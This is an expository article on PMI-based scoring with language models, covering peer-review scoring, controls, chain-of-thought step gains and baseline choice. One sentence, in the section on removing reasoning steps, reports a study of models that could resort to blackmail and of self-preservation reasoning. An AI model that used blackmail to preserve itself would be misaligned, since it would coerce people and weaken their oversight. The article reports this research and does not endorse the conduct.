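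The test separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than chance, and better models separated them better. But entailed sentences tended to be more probable after x than other sentences were, the opposite of what the theory predicted. This pattern held, with some weaker correlations, when the researchers compared entailed sentences only with neutral ones, leaving out contradictions. The predicted direction worked better for sentences that depend on "and" or "or", and mostly for those that depend on numbers.

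To find out why, they searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. These made up between 0.24% and 1.88% of the sentences they checked, depending on the source. They estimated that fewer than about 1 in 20,000 sentences would be entailed this way if writers always avoided redundancy. Of the examples, 44% repeated an earlier point and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant customer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon."

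Entailment tends to raise the score, because people draw conclusions and repeat themselves. But the score can't reliably classify a single pair, because the scores of pairs with and without entailment overlap a lot and the direction of the effect depends on the kind of sentence. Merrill and colleagues suspect that models overestimate p(y | y) because they tend to copy text from their context. Even in theory, E can be close to zero for rare pairs that nearly contradict each other.

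### Scoring peer reviews with GEM

The peer-review study by Xu and colleagues went further than the others in trying to remove the unwanted causes of a high score. Its score for a pair of reviews, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM), is meant to reward only shared judgments, not a shared style or topic.

To control for style, GEM first has GPT-4o rewrite both reviews as lists of short lines that begin with phrases such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer criticizes", leaving out details of the paper's content. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model then computes the PMI score of the two lists. GEM-S, a version that includes the paper's abstract in both prompts, controls for topic.

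Xu and colleagues also explain why more informative reviews should score higher. If one review is a degraded copy of another, for example with sentences missing, then by the data-processing inequality it cannot have more true mutual information with a third review than the original does. They prove that average scores keep this order up to an error ε, as long as the model's predictions are within a KL divergence of ε from the truth. This is a strong condition because the divergence covers entire reviews. ε could easily be several nats, while some of the systems they compared had average scores less than 1 apart. The case for GEM therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

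The first experiment used about 180 reviews that students in a machine-learning course wrote of each other's project proposals. An instructor had graded the reviews A, B or C. The table shows the rank correlation between each automatic score and those grades.

| Method | Correlation with grades |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap with other reviews) | −0.24 |
| BLEU (word overlap with other reviews) | 0.02 |
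| PMI score on the raw text | 0.30 |
| GEM (style removed) | 0.43 |
| GEM-S (style removed, abstract in both prompts) | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o asked to grade the review | 0.54 |

Removing style helped the most, which suggests that much of the raw score had little to do with the quality of the judgments. The word-overlap measures did not work at all, so the raw score must reflect more than shared words. With so few reviews, each correlation could easily be off by 0.06 or more, and the order of the last three is uncertain.

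In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues used the same 300 ICLR 2023 papers, with three human reviews each. They altered one review of each paper and compared its scores against the other two before and after. The table gives the change in the average score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as grader | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
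| Replace those sentences with empty filler | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o rewords the review | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 rewords the review | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Pad each section with stock phrases | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

A good measure should fall in the first two rows and stay level in the other three. GEM and GEM-S came close to this. GPT-4o, used as a grader, lowered its scores more when sentences were missing, but it also raised them for rewording and padding. It rated the fictitious reviews written from the abstract alone 0.72 standard deviations above the real ones, while both versions of GEM rated them lower.

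Later work supports the concern about direct grading. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 measures in which a language model judges a review, using 4,044 meaning-preserving rewrites of 674 human reviews. Most measures gave the rewrites systematically different scores, and few were stable enough in practice.

But GEM's resistance to padding and rewording seems to come largely from the rewriting step. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in that step, the correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.27, padding raised the GEM score by 0.14 standard deviations, and rewording by Llama 3.1 raised it by 0.12. A PMI score has no built-in protection against padding, so stock phrases that survive the rewriting can still affect it. The paper's results for the raw score don't show reliably how much the rewriting helps, because the paper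 gives the same three figures for the first three kinds of damage as for rewording and padding, and at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

The experiments also didn't test contradiction, since none of them turned a reviewer's praise into criticism or the reverse. If one reviewer criticises a paper's experiments and another praises them, both mention the experiments, so the first comment could make the second more probable. GEM may therefore reward a reviewer for raising the same issues as others, even if the reviewer disagrees with them.

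The value of agreement also depends on where the text comes from. Xu and colleagues point out that if all reviewers submitted text written by GPT-4o, the method might give GPT-4o the top score.

### Shared patterns that carry no meaning

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tested a log-probability score of the same type as GEM on ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and peer review. For each task, GPT-4o-mini wrote answers under about 30 different instructions. Some told it to do the task faithfully, and others told it to distort the content or make little effort. Robertson and Koyejo then measured how well the score ranked pairs of faithful answers above pairs with one faithful and one bad answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

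The score reached 0.66 to 0.74 on translation and summarisation but only 0.48 on ICLR reviews, which is no better than guessing. The reviews followed a fixed template, so most of what two of them shared may have had little to do with how careful they were. This is compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues, who measured changes in an average over 300 papers, because an average can change reliably even when the score of a single pair gives very little information.

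Robertson and Koyejo then added meaningless patterns to summaries of Reddit stories. They changed the case of every fifth letter, added a row of X's, or inserted short codes derived from the context. Three of the four patterns raised the average score, because a model that has seen a pattern once can predict it the second time. The measure's ability to tell good pairs from bad fell from 0.69 to between 0.55 and 0.62.

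Their alternative doesn't use token probabilities. It asks a model whether two texts have the same source, for real pairs and for shuffled ones, and computes

share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs rejected − 1

This measure stayed above 0.70 under all four patterns. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that a writer could still raise it by adding many details from the source, even useless ones.

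### Controls

Each unwanted cause of a high score has a control that changes one part of the comparison and keeps the rest the same. The table continues the library example, again with invented numbers. The target statement is always "The library will be shut in March."

| Text in the conditioned prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| x: The city library will close for repairs in March. | 13.9 |
| Paraphrase of x: Builders will keep readers out of the city's main book collection throughout March. | 8.4 |
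| Shuffled partner, same topic: The city library won a prize for its new reading room. | 7.3 |
| Shuffled partner, different topic: The council will repaint the town hall in June. | 1.2 |

**A shuffled partner.** Replace x with a sentence that belongs to another y. The partner about the town hall shares only the style of local news with x, so 1.2 nats is roughly what any such sentence would add. The partner about the prize also shares the topic. The score of x is 6.6 nats higher, and that difference is the part that depends on what x says about the library. Subtracting the two scores also cancels the baseline, log p(y), so problems with an empty baseline prompt disappear:

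score of x − score of partner = log p(y | x) − log p(y | partner)

Xu and colleagues used this control on 300 restaurants from the review site Yelp. When they replaced each review with a review of another restaurant chosen at random, the average GEM score fell by 0.52 standard deviations. This drop is clear on average but not large. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen real pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched pair only about 64% of the time. When both prompts included the type of restaurant, the drop was 0.28 standard deviations.

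Rewording x without changing its meaning shows how much of the score depends on wording. In the example, the score falls from 13.9 to 8.4, a drop of 5.5 nats that comes mostly from losing the repeated word "library". Rewording y as well is useful for the same reason. A paraphrase keeps the topic, so it cannot separate the effect of a shared topic from the effect of related meaning. It can also introduce a new style, so it is safer to use several paraphrases by different people or models.

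Comparing y with its negation mostly cancels the effects of topic and vocabulary, because the two sentences share them. Here y scores 13.9 and its negation 12.3, and the difference of 1.6 nats is the change in the log odds between them. At baseline y is 20 times as probable as its negation, and after x it is about 99 times as probable. If the difference is close to zero, x has made the subject more likely to come up without much changing the odds between y and its negation. The result still depends on how the model handles the word "not", which had mixed effects in experiments by Du and colleagues.

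**Conditioning on the topic.** Put a neutral statement of the topic, such as "This is about the city library", in both prompts. Suppose this reduces the contribution of "The library" from 7.1 nats to 0.4 and changes nothing else. The three scores then become:

| y | Score | Score given the topic |
|---|---|---|
| The library will be shut in March. | 13.9 | 7.2 |
| The library will not be shut in March. | 12.3 | 5.6 |
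| The library lends out musical instruments. | 7.5 | 0.8 |

The score for the sentence about instruments drops to almost nothing, as it should. The negation still scores 5.6, because knowing the topic doesn't settle whether the library will close. The topic statement should be short, because also mentioning the repairs would remove part of the meaning the score is supposed to measure.

The controls work best together, because each one rules out only some of the other causes of a high score. Shuffling a set of pairs needs no new text, since the other x's in the set can serve as partners for y. It also gives a simple significance test, because x has only a 1 in 100 chance of outscoring 99 shuffled partners on the same topic if it has no special connection to y.

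## Can it show which reasoning steps inform an answer?

A PMI score can show at which steps in a written chain of reasoning an answer becomes more probable under the scoring model. The score alone can't show that the model that wrote the chain needed those steps to reach its answer.

### Scoring a chain step by step

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a format known as chain of thought. To score the steps, take a question q, the steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and a fixed answer y, usually the correct one. After each step, stop the text, add a phrase such as "The final answer is", and read off the log-probability of y. The gain from step i is

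gain(i) = log p(y | q, s₁, …, sᵢ) − log p(y | q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

This is a conditional PMI score in which the step is x, and the question and the earlier steps are the shared context. In the sum of the gains, each log-probability from the middle of the chain appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain:

gain(1) + gain(2) + … + gain(n) = log p(y | q, s₁, …, sₙ) − log p(y | q)

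The right-hand side is the PMI score of the whole chain with the answer, given the question.

Take the question "A cinema has 14 rows of 12 seats and an audience of 30. How many seats are empty?" The answer is 138. Suppose that a model gives it a probability of 0.10 before any reasoning and then writes four steps, of which the second is wrong:

| Step | Probability of 138 afterwards | Gain (bits) |
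|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 14 × 12 seats. | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2. 14 × 12 = 158. | 0.05 | −2.00 |
| 3. Wait, 14 × 12 = 168. | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 4. 168 − 30 = 138. | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Whole chain | | 3.26 |

Step 3 has a larger gain than the whole chain because it also recovers the probability lost at step 2. Without the mistake in step 2, the same multiplication would have raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.80, a gain of 2 bits. So a step's gain measures what it adds at its place in one particular chain.

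The idea goes back at least to *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024), which defined a step's information gain as a conditional mutual information, an average over many questions, and added a version for single chains. It also predicted that once a chain reaches a sub-task the model could not have learned from its training data, later steps add no information. *MITS* (2025) instead uses PMI to compare the probability of the reasoning with and without the question, so its score does not involve the answer.

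### Three other versions

Papers from 2025 and 2026 also use "information gain" for other quantities. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measures the fall in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so an answer with a perplexity of 5 is as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely options at each token. For an answer of N tokens,

PPL(i) = exp( −(1/N) log p(y | q, s₁, …, sᵢ) )

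fall in perplexity(i) = PPL(i−1) − PPL(i)

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, measures the fall in the entropy of the answer. H(i) is the entropy of the scoring model's prediction after step i, averaged over the token positions of the answer:

fall in entropy(i) = H(i−1) − H(i)

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, score steps in which a model searches for documents. They compare the documents that the search found with random ones, and divide by N:

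gain from documents = (1/N) × [ log p(y | documents found) − average of log p(y | random documents) ]

Both terms also include the question and the earlier steps. These gains don't add up to the chain's PMI score, because the baseline for each step is a set of random documents, not the chain before that step. Liang and colleagues note that their quantity is a log-likelihood ratio, not Shannon's information gain.

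The cinema example shows how far the measures can disagree. To calculate the entropy, suppose that ten answers are equally likely at first and five after step 1. Step 2 then raises the probability of 128, the result of the wrong multiplication, to 0.90. After each of steps 2, 3 and 4, two other answers share the remaining probability equally.

| Step | Gain (bits) | Fall in perplexity | Fall in entropy (bits) |
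|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 14 × 12 seats. | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 2. 14 × 12 = 158. | −2.00 | −15.00 | 1.75 |
| 3. Wait, 14 × 12 = 168. | 4.00 | 18.75 | −0.35 |
| 4. 168 − 30 = 138. | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

Entropy falls most at the wrong step and rises at the correction. The fall in perplexity always has the same sign as the gain, but it exaggerates changes at low probabilities. A fall from 100 to 50 is fifty times as large as a fall from 2 to 1, although both double the probability of a one-token answer.

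### What the experiments found

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* trained two models with 7 billion parameters on medical and mathematical problems and used a third, untrained model to compute the perplexities. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, reduced the average fall in perplexity per step from 0.39 to 0.22 in medicine and from 0.13 to 0.09 in mathematics, but accuracy in mathematics rose from 40.5% to 51.9%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made the average fall slightly larger, at 0.42 in medicine and 0.15 in mathematics. The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning improves answers but weakens reasoning, reducing information gain by an average of 38.9%.

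The formula suggests a simpler reading. The paper averages the falls over all n steps, so the perplexities in the middle cancel and the result is

[ PPL(0) − PPL(n) ] / n

A chain with twice as many steps gets half the score for the same overall change. The fine-tuned models wrote more redundant steps, so their lower score may mostly reflect longer chains. The score also doesn't show which step mattered. Because the scores are on a perplexity scale, one of the five sets of medical questions accounts for almost four fifths of the paper's average. Its scores are about 9, while three of the other sets have scores below 0.35.

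*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the measure to reasoning about audio, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the scorer. It converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the step changes nothing.

Guo had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B solve competition problems from the MATH dataset and measured the entropy of the answer with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In correct solutions the entropy fell steadily. In incorrect solutions it stayed flat or rose in the harder subjects, and in the easier subjects it fell but stayed higher than in correct solutions. In human solutions the entropy dropped sharply in the first steps and then plateaued. Guo suggests discarding reasoning chains in which the entropy does not fall.

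An appendix repeats the analysis with the cross-entropy of the correct answer, from which the PMI score is computed. It did not consistently separate correct chains from incorrect ones, and it was often lower for the incorrect ones. This counts against PMI, though perhaps less than it appears to, because the correct and incorrect chains seem to come from different problems and Guo plotted the cross-entropy without subtracting its value before the reasoning. Some of the difference may therefore come from how easy the answers were to guess.

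These results are all averages over many chains, and the signal from a single step can be much weaker. In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) used problems in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They measured how much the entropy of the reasoning tokens, not of the answer, fell from one step to the next. This measure was about as good as guessing at telling correct steps from the first wrong step, scoring 0.49 to 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over whole chains, however, the entropy of correct and incorrect reasoning did diverge.

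Liang and colleagues used their gain as a reward for training small Qwen models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They rewarded each search query according to the documents it found. Across seven tests, the 3-billion-parameter model gave exactly correct answers 43.0% of the time with the reward and 40.3% without it. The reward brought no improvement when they used an empty baseline in place of random documents.

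In one of their examples, the question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The search found a text that names Wilhelm Wundt's father, which raised the log-probability of "Maximilian Wundt" by 1.72 nats per token. But the gain can also mislead. For a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the search correctly found that construction lasted from 1887 to 1889, yet the gain was −0.24 nats. The model already gave the answer a high probability, and the documents shifted some probability to other years. Liang and colleagues therefore ignore gains between −0.5 and 0.5. They also scale down negative gains, because at full strength the penalties trained the model to stop searching.

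### When entropy falls but the correct answer loses

Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask when falling entropy is a sign of progress toward the correct answer. They start with a case in which it is not:

1. A question has two possible answers, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 nats.
2. The model writes one of two steps, with equal chance. One step raises the correct answer to 0.9 and the other lowers it to 0.1.
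3. In both cases the entropy falls to 0.33 nats, so it falls by 0.37 nats every time.
4. The gain for the correct answer is log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 nats after one step and log(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.61 nats after the other. The average is −0.51 nats.

The average probability of the correct answer is still 0.5, but a drop of 0.4 lowers the logarithm more than a rise of 0.4 raises it. Whenever the probability before a step equals the average of the probabilities after it, the expected gain in log probability for any fixed answer is zero at best.

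The result changes if y is the answer the model goes on to give. After either step, the model gives the favoured answer 90% of the time, so the average gain is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats, which equals the fall in entropy. The step is therefore informative about the model's answer, but not about which answer is true.

Entropy tracks correctness only if the model moves toward the correct answer often enough. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues call this condition the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption, which requires the average gain for the correct answer to be positive among the steps that lower the entropy. In the example, the good step would have to come up more than 73% of the time. This could happen if the model's reasoning led to better answers than its initial 50/50 guess suggested.

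Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee this, because a base model learns to continue wrong reasoning as readily as right reasoning. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues therefore expected the condition to hold mainly after training on correct solutions. They tested sixteen models on four sets of questions, estimating the probability of each answer from 16 sampled continuations at regular points in the chain. For each chain, they computed the correlation between the entropy of the answer and the surprisal of the correct answer. A positive correlation means the two tend to rise and fall together. The table shows some of the averages for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for the algebra problems in MATH.

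| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning raised the correlation in every pair here. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning a small Gemma base model on worked solutions moved its correlation on GSM8K from negative to positive. Shuffling the tokens of the reasoning brought the correlation close to zero or below, so text length alone does not explain the result.

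The pattern has exceptions. The Qwen base models had high correlations on GSM8K without any instruction tuning, and the distilled DeepSeek model, trained specifically to reason, had the lowest correlation of all sixteen models on MATH. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues attribute the weak results on MATH to problems that are too hard for small models. Their limit of 600 tokens per chain may also have cut off the DeepSeek model's reasoning, which tends to be long. They did not test the condition itself, which would require estimates at every step, so the correlations are indirect evidence for it.

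### Why a gain is not proof of use

The model that writes a step often also scores it. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* used a separate scoring model because language models tend to favour their own text. But the gain then measures how informative the step is for the scoring model, which may have more or less knowledge than the model that wrote it.

When y is the writer's own answer, the score measures confidence, which can be useful. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) averages the probability of a model's final choice over all the steps of its reasoning on multiple-choice questions, giving later steps more weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, this average distinguished right from wrong answers with a score of 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. The entropy of the final output scored 0.54 to 0.59. A high average is still little evidence of why the model chose that answer.

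A step can also have a high gain because it restates the answer. In the cinema example, the sentence "The answer is 138" could raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.96, the same 3.26-bit gain as the whole chain. *RORA* (2024) describes this problem in written explanations and an earlier remedy, which compares the explanation with an empty one that only combines the question and the answer. Another remedy is to delete sentences that state the answer, but the other steps may still contain hints to it.

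Even a genuine calculation in the reasoning may not affect the model's answer. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) replaced the reasoning for each GSM8K problem with reasoning from a different problem. The model still got a fair share of the answers right, so it could often ignore the reasoning it was given.

A model may also have settled on an answer long before its reasoning ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three reasoning models after every sentence and measured their confidence in an answer. In chains that gpt-oss-20b wrote for MATH problems, the largest jump in confidence from one sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This jump came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b and 13–23% of the way through for a Gemma 4 model. Later sentences often expressed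 doubt or announced another check, but they barely changed the answer. These figures exclude chains in which reasoning made little difference.

Scalena and colleagues then altered a fifth of the numbers in the text. The model kept its answer in 61% of chains when the changes came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because the altered later text still followed an intact early part, while the altered early part appeared alone.

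### Removing or replacing a step

Changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes is a more direct test of whether the model uses that step. Deleting the step is often not enough. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that deleting a single step often had little effect because the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, deal with this redundancy by making two comparisons. They slightly change the numbers in a step and record how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too, which tests whether it is sufficient. The score is the average size of the two changes:

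score = ½ ( |change with intact earlier steps| + |change with altered earlier steps| )

On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, had a score of 0.005 or less. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps from another model's reasoning chains largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The method works better on calculations than on plans, which may contain no numbers to change.

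Another approach is to have the model continue the chain many times with and without a step, and compare the final answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 continuations per step. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote a sentence suggesting that it might have made an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, the sentence led it to a sign error, and the chance rose from 52% to 94%. Steps with a clear effect were rare. When a small model was allowed to reason at length, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. In such responses, little surprisal is left for later steps to remove.

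Stopping a model's reasoning after each step can rank the steps differently from letting it continue. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model. Calculations had the largest effect when they forced an answer after each sentence, while plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effect when they let the model continue. A plan such as "Let me convert the number to decimal first" barely changes an immediate answer, but it determines which calculations follow. Step gains also come from forced answers, so they probably understate the effect of plans too.

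When a reasoning step is removed and the rest of the chain is resampled, the model may write the missing step again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many attempts it takes to keep a sentence's content out of the chain, and measure its effect only when it is fully absent. In a test where models could resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) changes the model's parameters to alter the computation behind a step, and measures how much the model's confidence in the answer shifts.

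## How much do the prompt wording and the baseline change the score?

The prompt wording and the baseline can change the score enough to reverse which of two statements scores higher. A language model only gives the probability of a statement y after some text, so anyone who computes a PMI score has to choose a baseline prompt for p(y), and each choice gives a different value.

### Options for the baseline

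Suppose that the conditioned prompt is a heading followed by x, "Island news: The ferry has not run since Sunday." There are two candidates for y:

- The island's shops are short of bread.
- Storm warnings remain in force.

After this prompt, the bread sentence has a surprisal of 24.0 nats and the storm sentence has 21.0. The table compares five baselines. All the numbers are invented.

| Baseline prompt | Surprisal, bread | Surprisal, storm | Score, bread | Score, storm |
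|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 32.0 | 30.5 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Neutral phrase: "Here is a sentence:" | 31.0 | 29.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Phrase from the same domain: "Island news:" | 30.0 | 23.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Random statement: "Island news: The choir meets on Thursdays." | 30.5 | 25.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Average over 100 other island news statements | 29.0 | 23.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The storm sentence scores higher with the empty prompt and the neutral phrase, and the bread sentence scores higher with the other three baselines. The heading causes the reversal. Island news is full of storm warnings, so "Island news:" alone lowers the storm sentence's surprisal by 7.0 nats but the bread sentence's by only 2.0. The empty baseline has no heading, so the score includes the heading's effect as well as that of x. By the chain rule for PMI, 7.0 of the storm sentence's 9.5 nats come from the heading and 2.5 from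 the ferry.

With an empty prompt as the baseline, y is scored by how likely it is to open a document, which is rarely the quantity of interest. A neutral phrase avoids that problem but can also shift the probabilities, since "Here is a sentence:" might make text from a grammar exercise more likely. With a phrase that names the domain, the score measures what x adds once the kind of text is known. Replacing x with a random statement keeps y at about the same position in both prompts, but the score then depends on which statement is chosen.

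The average comes closest to the definition of PMI, because the true p(y) is the average of p(y | x′) over every statement x′ that could have replaced x, weighted by how often each occurs. It also largely answers the objection in Franke's *Pointwise mutual information scoring has nothing to do with pointwise mutual information* that y after a prompt and y without one are different events. But it needs the most computation, with one run for every x′.

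The baseline must average the probabilities of y after different statements, not their logarithms. If y has a surprisal of 20 nats after one statement and 30 after another, the average probability corresponds to a surprisal of 20.7 nats. Averaging the logarithms would give 25. A few statements that happen to fit y therefore determine nearly the whole average. A small sample often misses them, which makes the baseline probability too low and the score too high.

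The sample should also leave out x itself. If x is one of N sampled statements, the average is at least p(y | x) / N, so

score ≤ log [ p(y | x) / ( p(y | x) / N ) ] = log N

With ten statements, no score could exceed 2.3 nats, however strongly x and y depend on each other.

Oyama and colleagues tested whether an empty baseline, which takes less compute, can replace the average. For each of 26 models, they computed the mean score over 9,691 prompt-response pairs, once with the user's turn left empty and once with an average over ten prompts from other pairs. Across the models, the two sets of means had a correlation of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.69. The empty baseline is therefore a usable substitute for comparing models, although it ranks some of them differently. The two baselines could differ much more on a single pair, because averaging over thousands of pairs hides individual differences.

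The choice of baseline matters when comparing several y after the same x, as in the ferry example and in multiple-choice tests. The log p(y) term cancels when comparing several x as explanations of the same y, as in the comparison with a shuffled partner.

### Surface form competition

The domain phrase comes from research on multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with picking the option that has the highest p(y | x). One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so much of it goes to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are good answers but not among the options. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and a wrong option with more common wording, such as "puddle", can win. Holtzman and colleagues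 call this surface form competition. In another example, GPT-3 correctly chooses "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switches to "Canada" if "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

PMI offsets this by subtracting log p(y), which is low for rare wordings. But when Holtzman and colleagues estimated p(y) without any context, they found that the estimates "vary wildly". GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to give probabilities to excerpts without context, and many answers are very rare on the web. They therefore replaced the empty prompt with a short phrase that fits the task, usually the end of the conditioned prompt:

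domain-conditional PMI = log p(y | x, phrase) − log p(y | phrase)

The baseline can be conditioned on a short phrase, such as "because" for the prompt "The bar closed because", or "the answer is:" for a set of common-sense questions. The score is then conditional PMI with that phrase as the shared context z.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) with no worked examples in the prompt.

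| Test | Plain probability | Average log-probability per token | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI gave the best or joint best result on 62.5% of the 16 question sets for this model, and on 69% to 87% of them for the smaller GPT-2 and GPT-3 models.

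PMI fails on these datasets because subtracting the baseline removes clues in the wording of the options. A language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and many of them are strange in any context. The average log-probability reflects this strangeness, but PMI subtracts it. In ARC Easy, many of the right answers are stock phrases with a high baseline probability, and PMI removes that clue too. Subtracting the baseline helps when an option's wording alone gives no clue to whether it is right.

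Holtzman and colleagues concluded that surface form competition was the main reason for the gains. To test this, they reversed the COPA questions. They asked which cause makes "the bar closed" more probable, with prompts such as "It was 3 AM so", instead of which cause is more probable after "The bar closed because". Every option is then scored on the same string, so different wordings don't compete. This worked as intended in one example, where the causes "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30 AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 in the original question, but both gave the bar's closing a log-probability of about −12 in the reversed question.

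The accuracy figures support the conclusion less clearly. Plain probability did better on the reversed questions than on the originals for four of the eight models, equally well for one and worse for three. The largest model scored 83.6% on the reversed questions, slightly below its 85.2% on the originals with plain probability and well below its 89.2% with PMI. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gap to less natural phrasing in the reversed version. That may be right, but competition between wordings would then be only part of the reason PMI helped.

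### When subtracting a baseline helps

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition from other wordings could have changed the answer. Those wordings can have taken at most 1 minus the total probability of the listed options. If the leading option is ahead of the runner-up by more than that amount, the competition cannot have changed the answer. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the missing amount is 0.10. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45.

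Listing the options in the prompt reduces the probability that goes to answers outside them. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' answers on any of three tests. That leaves almost nothing for PMI to correct, and subtracting the baseline generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models in the study. PMI always helped when the prompt did not show the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting a baseline for base models prompted with only the question, but not for instruction-tuned models whose prompts list the options.

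They also point out that PMI creates a new kind of competition, between questions. An answer that fits many questions, such as "water", has a high baseline probability, so it gets a low score even when it is right.

The choice of baseline phrase may also matter. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers tried a version of PMI with "Answer:" or "A:" as the baseline prompt, and it improved results on only 5 of 17 datasets. Holtzman and colleagues found gains much more often with a phrase specific to each task, although the two evaluations also differed in other ways.

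Evaluators have since tended to pick a scoring rule for each test. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, compares PMI with plain probability and with averages per character and per token. On one set of questions, PMI was best for two thirds of the models and raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 48.4% to 54.2%. On another, it was best for none and lowered the same model's accuracy from 81.4% to 74.7%. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses PMI with "Answer:" as the baseline for OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and the harder ARC questions. For ARC Easy and HellaSwag, where PMI had failed in 2021, it divides by the number of characters instead. Choosing rules this way is sensible if the goal is to get the highest accuracy from a model, but higher accuracy does not make a rule a good measure of how much y depends on x.

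### Asking a model for the probabilities

All of these baselines use token probabilities. The alternative is to elicit the probabilities by asking a model to state them as numbers. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) tested this on 500 pairs from each of three datasets for which people's answers give the true PMI. The examples below show one pair from each dataset.

| Dataset | Example of x and y | p(y given x) | p(y) | PMI (nats) |
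|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations: the first word people say after a cue | "shove" and "push" | 0.94 | 0.0005 | 7.54 |
| GoEmotions: emotions that people find in Reddit comments | "That game hurt." and "sadness" | 0.40 | 0.033 | 2.51 |
| ChaosNLI: whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, or neither, according to 100 people | A boy walks "through the water" or "on water", and "contradiction" | 0.92 | 0.199 | 1.53 |

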